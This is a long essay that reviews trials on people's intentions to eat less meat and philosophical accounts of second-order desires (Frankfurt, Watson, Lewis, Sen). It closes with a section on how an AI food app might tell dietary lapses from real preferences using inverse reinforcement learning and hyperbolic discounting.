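To measure whether people do what they intend, researchers need to know how much meat each person ate before and how much less she means to eat. *The “Eat Less Meat” one-month challenge*, a French trial, recorded both for 73 participants, who said they ate meat about 10.5 times a week and pledged to eat it six times. If Maria made that pledge, a researcher could count how many times a week she exceeded it.

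People's general descriptions of their diet are a poor substitute for a record of their meals. In a survey described in Faunalytics' *Why Some People Stick With Meat-Free Monday And Others Don’t*, 15% of self-described vegetarians reported eating red meat, poultry or fish. *Personality and Meat Consumption Among Romantic Partners in Daily Life*, which uses a 28-day diary, suggests that such labels may partly reflect how people want to see themselves. People can misreport single meals too, but they have less to remember and less to interpret.

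Researchers also need to follow the same people over many meals. If people who strongly intend to eat less meat eat less of it than everyone else, this doesn't show that any of them eats less on days when her intention is stronger, since they may all be people who never liked meat much. Jekauc and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend measuring each person's intentions and behaviour repeatedly. In *Situations matter for meat consumption*, Wowra, Joanes and colleagues (2025) use a diary to study differences between one person's meals as well as between people.

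Repeated questions would also show whether people still intend to eat less meat. Laffan and colleagues asked about this before the diaries began, so someone who changed her mind a week later still counted as a meat reducer. They also had no comparison group of people without the intention. *Exploring when reducers and non-reducers eat red meat* (Laffan and Verfuerth, 2025) covers both groups, but its analysis is qualitative and so isn't suited to measuring how large the gap is.

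The evidence is mixed on whether people's intentions match what they eat over short periods, so asking them each morning what they intend to eat that day might not be a reliable guide. Laffan and colleagues cite research on unhealthy snacks in which people's intentions and behaviour matched closely, while Seffen and colleagues cite research in which people often failed to eat as they had intended only three hours earlier.

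Laffan and colleagues point out a further difficulty. Asking people about specific meals in advance is close to asking them to make a plan, and planning can help people do what they intend. If a researcher asks Maria at nine o'clock whether she means to have meat for lunch, the researcher can more easily tell whether a burger at one o'clock is a lapse, but Maria may also be less likely to order it.

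## Trials that help people keep the intention

A trial of a technique for resisting temptation can test whether people's stated intentions to eat less meat are real, as long as it gives them no new reasons to cut down and includes some people who don't intend to. Suppose a psychologist teaches Maria a technique for getting past the canteen grill, but tells her nothing new about cholesterol, animals or the climate. If she intends to eat less meat but gives in to temptation, the technique should help. If she only said she wanted to eat less because a friend would approve, it should do nothing for her. It should also do little for Pavel, who sees nothing wrong with eating meat and doesn't intend to cut down.

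If a technique worked for Maria, that wouldn't prove she had been akratic. Having to choose a number would also help if her problem was that "less" was too vague, and having to look up recipes would help if she didn't know what else to cook. So a trial can more easily show that an intention was real than what kept the person from acting on it.

### Mental contrasting and if-then plans

The closest thing to such a technique has the unwieldy name "mental contrasting with implementation intentions". In mental contrasting, a person imagines getting what she wants and then imagines what is stopping her. An implementation intention is a plan of the form "If X happens, then I will do Y". Loy, Wieber and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting Sustainable Food Consumption*, had people combine the two in four written steps, which Maria might complete like this:

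1. She sets a goal, which is to eat meat at no more than five of her fourteen lunches and dinners a week.
2. She lists the good things that would follow, picks the best and imagines it in detail. She pictures her doctor telling her in June that her cholesterol is down.
3. She lists the obstacles, picks the two main ones and imagines those too. Hers are the smell of the grill at lunch and coming home too tired to cook anything new.
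4. She writes two plans for each obstacle, one to overcome it and one to prevent it.

Her four plans might be:

- If I smell the grill in the queue, then I will go straight to the lentil counter.
- If I leave my desk for lunch, then I will take the stairs that come out by the salads.
- If I get home too tired to cook, then I will heat up the soup in the freezer.
- If I write my shopping list on Saturday, then I will add what I need for three dinners without meat.

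The plans are meant to help Maria recognise the situation when it comes and act without deciding again. This fits Holton's view that people keep resolutions mainly by not reconsidering them. Making the plans herself also seems to matter. Loy and colleagues cite research on unhealthy snacking in which plans worked when people named their own triggers, but not when the researchers chose them.

The second step involves reasons to some extent, because Maria has to dwell on a benefit. She learns nothing new from it, but she may come to care more about a reason she already had.

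### Whether plans help only those who intend to cut down

Loy and colleagues tested the technique on 60 people at a German university, most of them students. They advertised a study on meat consumption and didn't require people to want to eat less, so they could compare people with weak and strong intentions. On a seven-point scale of intention, 38% scored below the midpoint.

Everyone kept a food diary for a week and then read a text about the environmental, health, ethical and social arguments for eating less meat. Half of them also went through the four steps. Because everyone read the text, the text alone can't explain a difference between the groups. Both groups kept diaries again in the following week and in week 5, and 55 people finished.

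By week 5, the people with plans were eating 50 grams less meat a day than at the start, and the others 27 grams less. Among those with plans, people who had begun with a stronger intention cut down more, by about 13 grams a day for each extra point on the scale, but intention didn't predict how much the others cut down. We would expect roughly this if many of the intentions were real and people needed help to carry them out.

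However, the people with plans started at about 109 grams a day and the others at 87, and by week 5 they were eating 58 and 60. So nearly all of the extra reduction came from starting higher. People who eat more meat have more to cut, and some may have eaten more than usual in the first week. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with 23 people from each group, matched on how much they ate at the start. Plans still made intention a better predictor in the week after the training, but by week 5 the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

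People without plans cut down by about the same amount whatever they had intended, which is also odd. The text, the diary or a wish to please the researchers may have influenced people who did not intend to eat less meat.

### Larger trials

Three larger trials tested other kinds of help. Frie, Stewart and colleagues tested OPTIMISE, a website where people set a goal and plan one action a day (*Effectiveness of an Online Programme to Tackle Individual’s Meat Intake through SElf-regulation*, 2022). Seffen and colleagues sent German students daily tips on self-control. Piazza, Gregson and colleagues asked people to pledge to eat no meat for 28 days (*Monitoring a meat-free pledge with smartphones*, 2021). Participants in all three trials reported their own meals.

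| Trial | People | Comparison group | Extra reduction at first | Extra reduction about a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loy and colleagues | 60, of whom 55 finished | Same text, no plans | 19 g a day (could be chance) | 23 g a day |
| Frie and colleagues | 151 UK adults who wanted to eat less; 135 in week 5, 132 in week 9 | Told to cut down, no guidance | 40 g a day | 12 g a day (could be chance) |
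| Seffen and colleagues | 156 students willing to eat less; 132 in week 9 | Told to cut down, diary reminders only | About 1 g per main meal (could be chance) | None detectable |
| Piazza and colleagues | 420 recruited in three countries, 325 analysed; 266 a month later | Same daily questions, no pledge | Less meat during the 28 days | Pledgers no longer below their starting level |

People using the OPTIMISE website could choose from 26 actions, such as halving the meat in a dish and doubling the vegetables. Each day they planned when and how they would do one of them, and the next morning they reported whether they had. They also received weekly feedback on how their meat eating affected their health and the environment. Because the feedback gave them new reasons in addition to their plans, we can't tell from the trial which of the two helped. We also can't tell whether the website would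 have worked as well for people who didn't want to eat less meat, since everyone in the trial did.

The website's advantage shrank between weeks 5 and 9. People who had used it went from 96 grams of meat a day back up to 107, while the comparison group continued to cut down, from 138 to 122. Both groups had started above 220 grams, though that figure may be too high because twelve people reported days on which they ate more than 1.5 kilograms, nearly all in the first week. Without them, the website's advantage in week 5 was 33 grams rather than 40. More people had also dropped out of the website group by then (12 of 79) than out of the comparison group (4 of 72). If the people who dropped out of the website group were doing badly, the results overstate the website's benefit.

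The researchers then opened the website to the public. *Evaluation of OPTIMISE (Online Programme to Tackle Individual’s Meat Intake Through Self-regulation)* (Stewart, Piernas and colleagues, 2022) reports that 289 people who wanted to eat less meat began the programme, but only 77 were left in week 5 and 55 in week 9. Those who remained had cut their meat intake by an estimated 57 grams a day by week 5 and 49 grams by week 9. The paper also reports a 58% fall by week 5, but that figure compares the average for all 289 people at the start with the average for the 77 who stayed.

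The trial had no comparison group, and the people who dropped out had been less motivated from the start, so the website may have helped keen people do what they intended, or they may have been about to cut down anyway. Among those who stayed, neither initial motivation nor the number of sessions completed predicted how much less meat they ate.

Seffen and colleagues' tips were closer to pure advice on self-control. Some were meant for before a temptation arises, such as choosing a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes. Others were meant for once it has arisen, such as looking at the vegetarian part of the menu, thinking about the consequences or using willpower. According to the process model of self-control, the first kind should work better, because avoiding a temptation is easier than resisting it. The students found the first kind more helpful, but those who received it didn't clearly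 eat less meat than those who received the other kind.

Tips raised the odds of a meat-free meal somewhat more than reminders alone. An effect of this size would turn a 70% chance of a meat-free meal into about 75%, or one more meat-free meal in a week of 21 meals. It was too small to make a detectable difference to the total amount of meat students ate. The researchers recruited fewer than the 252 students they had hoped for, so they may have missed a small benefit, and they didn't record whether students followed the tips. The tips were the same for everyone, unlike plans that people write about their own obstacles. Seffen and colleagues cite another trial, lasting only a week, in which if-then plans helped committed people eat less meat.

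The comparison groups in both trials cut down on meat a great deal, and the researchers think this was probably largely because they recorded what they ate. OPTIMISE users rated daily tracking as the most useful part of the programme. A diary would let Maria see how much meat she eats, which would help most if her problem was that no single burger seemed to count, but it wouldn't give her a way to resist the grill.

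### Why a vegetarian default says less

A default is what people get if they don't ask for something else. Ardesch, Klaperski-van der Wal and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging*, studied a university cafeteria in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, that began to display only vegetarian food at lunch. Customers could still buy meat for about the same price, but they had to find it on a screen above the counter and ask for it. (Hot meat snacks stayed on display, further back.)

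Items with meat made up 49% of the cafeteria's sales (604 of 1,245 items) in two weeks before it changed the default, 11% (168 of 1,493) in the two weeks after, and 6% (78 of 1,361) in another two-week count ten weeks later. The default may not explain the whole drop, because the cafeteria also offered fewer meat dishes and more vegetarian ones, and the researchers had no other cafeteria to compare it with. They also didn't know what people ate at home.

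Even so, this is a much larger change than the self-control trials produced, though we learn less from it about what people value. The display might help Maria by keeping the burgers out of her sight. It might also change what Pavel has for lunch, since he doesn't much care and takes whatever is in front of him.

Ardesch and colleagues couldn't separate people like Maria from people like Pavel, because the cafeteria gave them only total sales. They surveyed 227 regular customers but couldn't link the answers to purchases. Some questions came very close to describing akrasia, asking whether people thought it would be better to eat more vegetarian meals but failed to do so. The average answer hardly changed after the cafeteria introduced the default. If the default had let many people eat as they thought best, we might expect fewer to report failing. But lunch is only one meal, and the researchers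 surveyed different people each time.

*Veg on the menu?* (Hielkema, Onwezen and Reinders, 2022) separated people who were trying to eat less meat from people who weren't. According to Ardesch and colleagues, a vegetarian default had a larger effect on those with no intention of cutting down. We would expect the opposite if the default only helped people carry out their intentions. People who were already cutting down may have been choosing vegetarian dishes anyway, leaving less for the default to change. Choosing a vegetarian dish because it is the default doesn't show that someone wanted to eat less meat.

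Defaults can also work when there is no food nearby to tempt people. *Nudging Healthy and Sustainable Food Choices* (2025) describes an experiment at three conferences that randomly assigned guests registering online a vegetarian or non-vegetarian lunch as the default. Asking guests at the start of such a form whether they intended to eat less meat would show whose choices the default changes. It still wouldn't show that those guests had been struggling with temptation, since they were choosing lunch at a computer.

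### Pledges, and restraints that cost something

A pledge seems to be better evidence than a default, because the person has to agree to it. Piazza and colleagues randomly assigned groups of participants in the UK, Germany and Australia either to pledge 28 days without meat or just to report what they ate. Every afternoon, an app asked them about their meals and cravings and requested a photo of their main meal, partly to discourage misreporting.

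Pledgers ate less meat than the others in all three countries. The estimates imply about 25% less in the UK, about 50% less in Australia and nearly 80% less in Germany, where 43% of the participants already described themselves as semi-vegetarians. Pledgers also reported stronger cravings for meat. This suggests many were holding back from something they still wanted, and it is some of the better evidence that self-control was involved. But a month later they no longer ate less meat than at the start. Seffen and colleagues report a similar pattern for the French one-month challenge, whose effect had faded by the three-month follow-up.

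Piazza and colleagues predicted that the pledge would work best for people who felt conflicted about eating meat. That result would have supported the view that such people need help acting on their own values. But in the main analysis, conflicted people ate less meat whether or not they had pledged, and the pledge didn't clearly help them more than anyone else. This finding was different when the researchers counted fish as meat. Pledgers who began with stronger intentions also ate less, but the researchers asked only pledgers about their intentions, so it isn't clear whether the pledge helped them or they would have eaten less anyway.

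Agreeing to this pledge is very weak evidence of what a person endorses. Nobody declined at Lancaster, the British site, but the researchers asked people only to do their best and promised no penalty for failing. Anyone who didn't want to pledge had to leave the study and give up a £30 payment.

People reveal more about what they want when they pay to restrict their own choices than when they answer a survey. Suppose Maria's canteen sells a weekly lunch card for £35 that buys any dish, and another for £37 that buys only dishes without meat. The £35 card would also let her have lentils every day. If she only wanted whatever she fancied at each lunch, she would have no reason to pay £2 more for fewer options. If she buys the £37 card, she probably expects that she would otherwise order burgers, and wants to prevent it. To please a friend, she might say in a survey that she wants to eat less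 meat, but she is less likely to pay extra every week for that reason.

Other restraints are harder to interpret. Maria could give a friend £50 and get it back only if she keeps to five meat meals a week. But if she is certain she will succeed, she expects to lose nothing, so the deposit may show confidence more than commitment. She could also order all her lunches on Monday morning. This would be evidence of commitment if she chose an order she couldn't change over an equally priced one she could.

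Refusing a restraint is weak evidence that she doesn't endorse eating less. She may be short of money, believe she can manage without help, or want to be free to have a burger at a colleague's farewell meal. Buying the card shows what she endorsed on Monday, but by Thursday she could have changed her mind and be annoyed that she can't use it to buy a burger.

None of these trials of plans, tips and pledges let people pay for a restraint. Participants instead received money or course credit. The closest thing to such a payment was the time that members of the public gave to OPTIMISE, where the only material reward was entry into a draw for a gift card. Only 27% were still taking part in week 5, compared with 89% in the trial that paid people for each session. Those 27% probably did want to eat less meat, but the rest may have wanted to as well and just disliked filling in forms.

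### How much of the problem is temptation

When OPTIMISE users in the randomised trial failed to carry out that day's plan, the website asked them why. Frie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten kinds of obstacle, with 198 mentions in total. Other people accounted for 56, lack of time or inconvenience for 53 and leftovers for 29. Only 13 (about 7%) were about wanting meat or being tempted.

One participant added ham to a vegetarian meal because their husband looked disappointed when he heard what was for dinner. This may not have been weakness of will, if pleasing him mattered more to the participant that evening than keeping to the plan. People may find it easier to blame a husband than their own appetite, so the 7% figure for temptation could be too low, but it would have to be far too low for temptation to be the main obstacle.

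Frie and colleagues also asked people whether they lacked the willpower, cooking skills or ideas to eat without meat. Using the website didn't change the average score on these questions, and it helped people with low confidence about as much as people with high confidence. If the website worked by making up for weak willpower, we might expect the least confident people to gain the most. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the score mixes willpower with cooking, and a trial of 151 people is too small to detect modest differences between subgroups.

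Together, the trials make it unlikely that most of these people's intentions were empty. It's still possible, because people who have told a researcher that they want to eat less meat, and are being paid to report their meals, may report less meat than they eat. Receipts, like those Schwitzgebel and colleagues used, would be a better check. The trials also don't show that people who cut down will keep to it for long, since none of the four followed people for much more than two months. Maria could do well in any of them and be back at ten meat meals a week by the end of the year.

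The evidence that self-control is the main obstacle is weaker. Only Loy and colleagues directly tested whether plans help people with strong intentions more than people with weak ones, and just 27 of the people they analysed had made plans. Pledgers' cravings suggest that temptation is part of the problem, but the reasons OPTIMISE users gave suggest that it often matters less than families, busy evenings and food that would otherwise go to waste.

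## Wanting not to want meat

In Piazza and colleagues' trial, people who pledged to give up meat for 28 days ate less of it but craved it more. Someone who only wanted to eat less meat would call that a success, but someone who wanted to stop craving it would probably be disappointed.

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) argued that second-order desires, such as the wish to stop craving meat, matter a great deal. He wrote about drugs rather than food, but most of his cases have close equivalents among meat eaters.

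### Frankfurt's addicts

Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. If Maria wants both a burger and lentils and orders the burger, her will is her desire for the burger, even if she had firmly intended to order the lentils.

A person can have a second-order desire without wanting her will to be different. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving for the drug, so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and might even make sure that he couldn't. Similarly, someone who designs plant-based burgers and has never liked meat might wish she craved beef for a week, to learn what her customers miss. Eating a beef burger wouldn't satisfy that wish, because what she wants is to feel the craving.

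Other second-order desires are about which desire a person acts on, and Frankfurt calls these second-order volitions. Maria has one if she wants her desire for the lentils to be the one she acts on. This is only possible if she already wants the lentils at least a little. A person who says "I wish I wanted to eat less meat", and means that she doesn't want to at all, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

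Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, but always loses. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The "wanton" addict may be clever about getting the drug, and may even feel torn about taking it, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded.

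Maria's brother seems to be a willing bacon eater. Pavel, who sees nothing wrong with eating meat, may be a wanton about it, since he can compare burgers without asking whether he wants to like them. Frankfurt thinks adults act wantonly some of the time, so the label is only mildly critical. Ruth resembles the unwilling addict if she wants to act on her desire for another dish. But she could have ordered that dish, whereas the addict couldn't have refused the drug. The addict therefore isn't akratic on the usual definition, which requires a free action.

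Frankfurt denies that wantons are persons. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Frankfurt II* call this "a bit stipulative", since an adult without second-order volitions would surely still be a person. This objection seems right, but we can call Pavel a wanton about burgers without doubting that he is a person.

### Three people who want to eat less meat

Suppose Helen, Omar and Grace all tell a pollster that they want to eat less meat.

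Helen wants to stop craving meat. She dislikes spending every morning thinking about lunch, and she would like to walk past the grill without wanting anything from it.

Omar likes feeling hungry when he smells the grill, and thinks he would be missing something if he didn't. He just wants to act on his desire for the lentils when he gets to the counter.

Grace wants to lower her cholesterol. She wants to eat less meat because her doctor recommended it, and she doesn't care what she craves or which desire moves her as long as she eats less.

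Helen would take a harmless pill that permanently removed her taste for meat, and Omar would refuse it. Grace might take it if it was less trouble than planning her meals. If the canteen stopped selling meat instead, Grace would be satisfied. Helen would eat the lentils and still crave burgers. Omar would eat the lentils because there was nothing else, so his desire for them wouldn't have overcome his craving for meat. If the burgers came back and all three could reliably order lentils while still craving meat, Omar would have exactly what he wanted and Grace would be satisfied, but Helen would not.

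### Why a second-order desire isn't a judgement

Frankfurt says in a footnote that second-order desires need not be a person's considered opinion of her own appetites. People can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought or any moral view, and these volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. A better judgement, by contrast, is a verdict about what to do.

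People can have such a judgement without the desire. Watson (1975) points out in *Free Agency* that we value eating partly because we have an appetite for food. Most of us would feel we had lost something if we never got hungry again and lived on tasteless capsules. He also contrasts two men who disapprove of having sex. One has decided that celibacy is the most fulfilling life for him, but accepts that he is giving up something good. The other believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he doesn't think he is giving up anything good.

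Maria may be like the first man. She judges that the lentils would be better because of her cholesterol, but thinks she would be giving up something good by missing the burger. She may even hope that she will always love burgers, so that one on her birthday is still a treat. If she orders one today against her judgement, she is akratic, even though she doesn't want to change her tastes.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose Pavel moves in with a vegetarian and wishes he enjoyed lentils, because it would be nice to share dinner. He doesn't think there is anything wrong with his present tastes, and given those tastes, he judges a burger to be the better dinner for him. So he has a second-order desire to like lentils, but he isn't akratic when he eats the burger.

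### Lewis on valuing

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), the philosopher David Lewis argued that valuing something means desiring to desire it, rather than believing or judging it to be good. On his account, an addict can desire a drug without valuing it if he doesn't want to desire it.

This fits Helen and Omar quite well. Helen craves burgers but doesn't want to, so she doesn't value them. Omar wants to go on craving them, so he values them. If he also wants to want lentils, he values both and has to choose between them.

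Lewis's account doesn't fit Grace. She has no desires about her desires, so it implies that she doesn't value eating less meat, even if she judges it best and plans her week around it. The woman who designs plant-based burgers is a problem too, because she wants to crave beef but doesn't seem to value eating it. Lewis could exclude her by counting only desires that people want to have for their own sake, but this wouldn't help with Grace.

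What Maria values therefore depends on which of these people she resembles. We can't tell which from her statement that she wants to eat less meat, because wanting to eat less meat is a first-order desire.

Lewis also distinguishes what someone values from what is valuable. Roughly, he thinks something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning when we imagine it as fully and vividly as possible. Maria may have imagined eating less meat only as a series of lunches without burgers. If she vividly imagined life a year later, after learning to cook ten other dishes, she might want to want that life or she might find it dreary, and her present second-order desires don't determine which.

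### Ranking one's own preferences

Economists have a similar idea, which they and AI researchers often call a meta-preference. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected to describing a person with a single ranking of her options. The blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes his complaint that economists expect this one ranking to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe what she chooses. Sen wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

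Sen was especially interested in what he called commitment, which he contrasted with sympathy. Someone acts from sympathy if the thought of a slaughterhouse makes her feel ill and she avoids meat partly to feel better. If the thought doesn't upset her, but she avoids meat because she thinks slaughter is wrong, she acts from commitment. She may then enjoy her meals less, so a ranking of what is best for her wouldn't explain her choice.

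He therefore proposed metarankings, which rank whole preference rankings. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) quotes him as saying that they reflect what a person "would like his preference to be". Suppose the canteen sells burgers, chicken and lentils, and Maria likes them in that order. Of the six possible orders, she might most like to have the one that puts lentils first, then chicken, then burgers, or, failing that, one that puts chicken first and burgers last. Her metaranking shows not only that she would like a different appetite but also which partial changes she would welcome. Those changes matter to someone who wants to eat less meat rather than none.

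The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's "Preferences among Preferences" (1974), which Watson cites, is closer to Frankfurt. Jeffrey allowed a person to rank her own preferences along with everything else. If B is eating the burger, L is eating the lentils and "≻" means "is preferred to", Maria's preferences might be:

- B ≻ L
- (L ≻ B) ≻ (B ≻ L)

The first line means that she prefers the burger. The second means that she would rather be someone who preferred the lentils. The two don't contradict each other, because the first ranks two lunches and the second ranks two preferences.

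It is harder to find out what someone's metaranking is. Silva-Leander asks what choices can reveal about a person who has both a ranking based on her own interests and a reasoned one that she shares with other members of a group. He concludes that, without more information, we can't tell which ranking was behind a choice. He also assumes that someone whose rankings strictly conflict will choose both options. That may describe Maria, who has ten meals with meat and four without, but it leaves out anyone who eats a burger every day and wishes she preferred something else. His definition is also narrower than Sen's phrase suggests, since Maria could want different tastes to protect her own heart, without any thought of a common interest.

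### Watson's objection

Frankfurt introduced second-order volitions to explain how a person can side with one desire against another. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. This makes that desire more truly his own, so he can say that the craving moved him to take the drug against his will.

Watson replies that a second-order volition is itself only a desire. Suppose Maria wants the burger, wants the lentils and wants to act on her desire for the lentils. Frankfurt would say that she has identified with that desire. But on Watson's view this only adds a third desire, and we still need to know why the third represents Maria's own position. She might be a wanton about it, in that she doesn't care whether it influences what she does.

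We could add that she wants to be moved by her second-order volition. But the same question arises about this third-order desire, so we would need a fourth-order desire, and so on without end. Adding levels doesn't help if the desires on each level have no more authority than those below.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem and argued that a person can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying "decisively" with one of her first-order desires. Her commitment then "resounds" through all the higher orders. If Maria wants without reservation to be moved by her desire for the lentils, there is no further question about whether she wants to want that.

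Watson finds this unhelpful. If being decisive just means refusing to consider desires of a higher order, it is arbitrary. If it means something more, the commitment matters rather than the order of the desire. Maria might as well commit herself directly to an action, such as ordering the lentils, which doesn't require her to have any desires about her desires.

This objection seems right about lunch, because people who are deciding what to eat mostly think about the food.

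Watson adds that people often come to value things they hadn't wanted before. When Maria's doctor tells her about her cholesterol, she may judge that she should eat lentils even though she has never wanted them, so she isn't just choosing among cravings she already has.

### Frankfurt's later answers

According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later articles extend to a person's higher-order desires the question he first raised about her cravings. To have the will she wants, she has to identify wholeheartedly with some of those higher-order desires rather than others.

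In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a bill could keep checking it forever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that the answer is right, because she expects every further check to give the same result. Similarly, Maria can stop asking what she wants to want once she is confident that more thought wouldn't change her mind.

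This is a better answer than "resounds", because it gives her a reason to stop. But the reason is a belief about where further thought would lead, which looks more like a judgement than a desire of any order. In 1992 Frankfurt suggested instead that being wholehearted means being satisfied, or having no interest in changing one's desires. That ends the regress, since having no such interest isn't another desire. However, people can also lose interest in changing because they are tired of trying. If Maria gave up on changing her appetite after a discouraging year, it would be odd to conclude that she now endorsed her love of burgers.

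### Watson's alternative

Watson distinguishes what a person values from what moves her. Her values are the principles and ends she would describe as part of a good and defensible life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. She uses these values and her factual beliefs to judge what to do, all things considered. Her actions are unfree when other motives prevent her from acting on those judgements.

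On this account, Maria's better judgement represents her own standpoint, and she doesn't need any second-order desires for that. Grace is no longer a puzzle either, because she values eating less meat whether or not she cares about her cravings. Watson also avoids Hare's conclusion that people who eat burgers can't really think they shouldn't. He says only that if someone was never inclined to act on a supposed value, we would have reason to doubt that she held it. Maria could order the burger and still pass that test, as long as she is sometimes inclined to order the lentils.

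According to Watson, feelings that seem to express a person's values don't always do so. Someone whose parents taught her that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about divorcing although she no longer sees anything wrong with it. In the same way, a woman from a vegetarian family might feel guilty about eating a burger because of her upbringing, even though she judges it to be acceptable.

Watson also recognises that a desire can temporarily influence a person's judgement, as happened when Colin smelled the sausages. He expects such a person to regret it once calm, but admits that cases like this make it hard to identify what someone values.

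A more serious problem is that people can be half-hearted about their values too. Watson argues that nobody can step back from all her values at once, because she can only reject some of them by relying on others. That is plausible, but Maria only needs to step back from one. She might judge it best to eat less meat, yet find the part of her that thinks so rather joyless and like the part that wants the burger. Watson later accepted that people can fully embrace an action that they don't judge best. If so, a person's better judgement doesn't always represent the whole person, though it still seems a better guide than a second-order desire.

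### Maria's grandmother

Suppose Maria does have second-order desires, and they conflict. She wants to lose her taste for meat, but she also wants to remain someone who enjoys the beef stew her grandmother has made for her since she was four.

Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict between her second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition, because she has no preference about which first-order desire should be her will. If the conflict is severe enough, he thinks, it can paralyse her or leave her a "helpless bystander" to her own desires. This seems much too dramatic for a choice about whether to eat meat, but it does show that we can't always tell from a person's second-order desires which first-order desire she sides with.

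A third-order desire might not help. Maria could wish she cared less about the stew, so that changing would be easier, and also be glad she isn't the sort of person who could stop caring about it.

She could try to make her desires more specific, so that she wants to lose her taste for canteen burgers but keep her taste for the stew. But tastes are not so easy to separate, and if she loves both dishes for the same rich, meaty flavour, she may have to keep both tastes or lose both.

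Watson's approach is more useful here because it starts with the question of what to do. If Maria visits her grandmother once a month, the stew accounts for 12 of her 520 meat meals a year. She can wholeheartedly judge that it is best to eat the stew and to have lentils at work. She may never decide whether she would like to lose her taste for meat, and her second-order desires would then still conflict. But she would still know what she thinks she should eat, and she would still be akratic when she orders a burger on Tuesday.

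### Has anyone measured this?

The questions in surveys of meat reducers are mostly about eating. People tell Ipsos how likely they are to eat less meat, the Sentience Institute that they are trying to, or Laffan and colleagues that they intend to. Helen, Omar and Grace could all give the same answers. To treat those answers as second-order desires, we have to assume that people who want to eat less meat also want that desire to override their appetite for meat. This is often a reasonable assumption, since the reasons for eating lentils are usually also reasons for wanting to be moved to eat them. But even when it is true, it doesn't show whether someone wants to lose the appetite.

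Other measures come closer to capturing second-order desires but still don't isolate them. At each meal, Laffan and colleagues recorded the wish for meat, which is a first-order desire. The regret could reflect a judgement, a second-order desire or just an upbringing. People who feel torn about meat may have two conflicting first-order desires, as a wanton can.

Lades and Delaney probably came closest when they asked whether people had tried to resist their desires to eat. Someone who resists a desire usually doesn't want it to move her, so this is some evidence of a second-order volition. But they asked about desires for any food, and Omar would resist a burger without wishing to be rid of his craving. The measure also misses people who don't need to resist. Frankfurt points out that some people are moved without a struggle by the desires they want to be moved by.

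Research on addiction suggests another approach. Heyman (2017) uses Frankfurt's definition of free will to propose a test that addicts pass if they don't want to desire drugs and manage to stop craving them. Researchers could ask meat reducers whether they would like to stop craving meat and, a year later, whether they still crave it. This test would suit Helen, but it is stricter than Frankfurt's account. Under his account, a person who still craves burgers but always acts on her desire for lentils has the will she wants, yet she would fail the test because the craving remains.

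A pollster could ask, "Would you be glad if you woke up tomorrow and no longer liked meat?" Helen would say yes and Omar would say no. Asking people which desire they want to win would be trickier, because the question could produce the volition it was meant to measure. Grace has never thought about it, but if someone asked her at the counter, she would probably say she wanted her desire for the lentils to win.

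## How an AI system could tell a lapse from a preference

A pollster can ask Maria whether she would be glad to stop liking meat, but a food-delivery app has to rely mostly on her orders. To infer her values from those orders, its designers first have to assume something about how people choose. The system then looks for the preferences that would make her orders most likely under that assumption. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most reward.

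The simplest assumption is that people always choose what they value most. If so, every steak Maria orders shows that she preferred steak to everything else on the menu, so no meal can count as a lapse. It also makes it hard to explain why she eats meat at ten meals a week and not at the other four, unless her preferences change from meal to meal.

Designers therefore often assume that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not every time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality:

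P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

If β is zero, people choose at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably they pick the best option. Suppose β is 1. Maria eats meat at 520 meals a year and something else at 208, so she chooses meat 2.5 times as often. The model fits this best if meat is worth about 0.92 more to her than the alternative, because exp(0.92) is about 2.5. But if Maria thinks the meatless meals are better, the model gets her preference backwards and treats those 208 meals as the mistakes.

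The app's predictions wouldn't reveal the error. It could correctly forecast that Maria will eat meat at about ten of her next fourteen meals, just as someone could correctly forecast that a smoker who wishes she could quit will smoke tomorrow.

### Steak now or stew later

Mistakes caused by temptation mostly happen when the tempting thing is close, so they aren't random. Psychologists and economists often describe this with hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a reward of value V that is d steps away counts as V/(1+d) when a person chooses.

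Suppose a steak is worth 8 to Maria, and she gets that value as she eats it at dinner. A bean stew is worth 12, but she gets the value one step later, because what she likes most about it is how she feels the next morning.

| When she chooses | Steak | Stew | What she picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps before dinner | 8/4 = 2 | 12/5 = 2.4 | Stew |
| Two steps before | 8/3 = 2.7 | 12/4 = 3 | Stew |
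| One step before | 8/2 = 4 | 12/3 = 4 | Either |
| At dinner | 8/1 = 8 | 12/2 = 6 | Steak |

The underlying value of each meal stays the same throughout. Maria switches because an extra step of waiting halves the value of something she could have now, but takes only a fifth off something already three steps away. If each step reduced the value by a fixed percentage, she would never switch. At 25% a step, for example, the stew would count as 9 at dinner and the steak as 8, and the stew would also count for more at every earlier time.

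Suppose the app sees only that Maria ordered steak at dinner. A model that assumes she is a rational chooser, and ignores delay, infers that steak is worth more to her than stew. A model that allows for temptation infers only that the stew is worth less than twice as much as the steak. That is true of Maria, but it would also be true of Pavel, who sees nothing wrong with meat, if the stew was worth 6 to him. So allowing for temptation leaves open the possibility that Maria valued the stew more, but doesn't show that she did.

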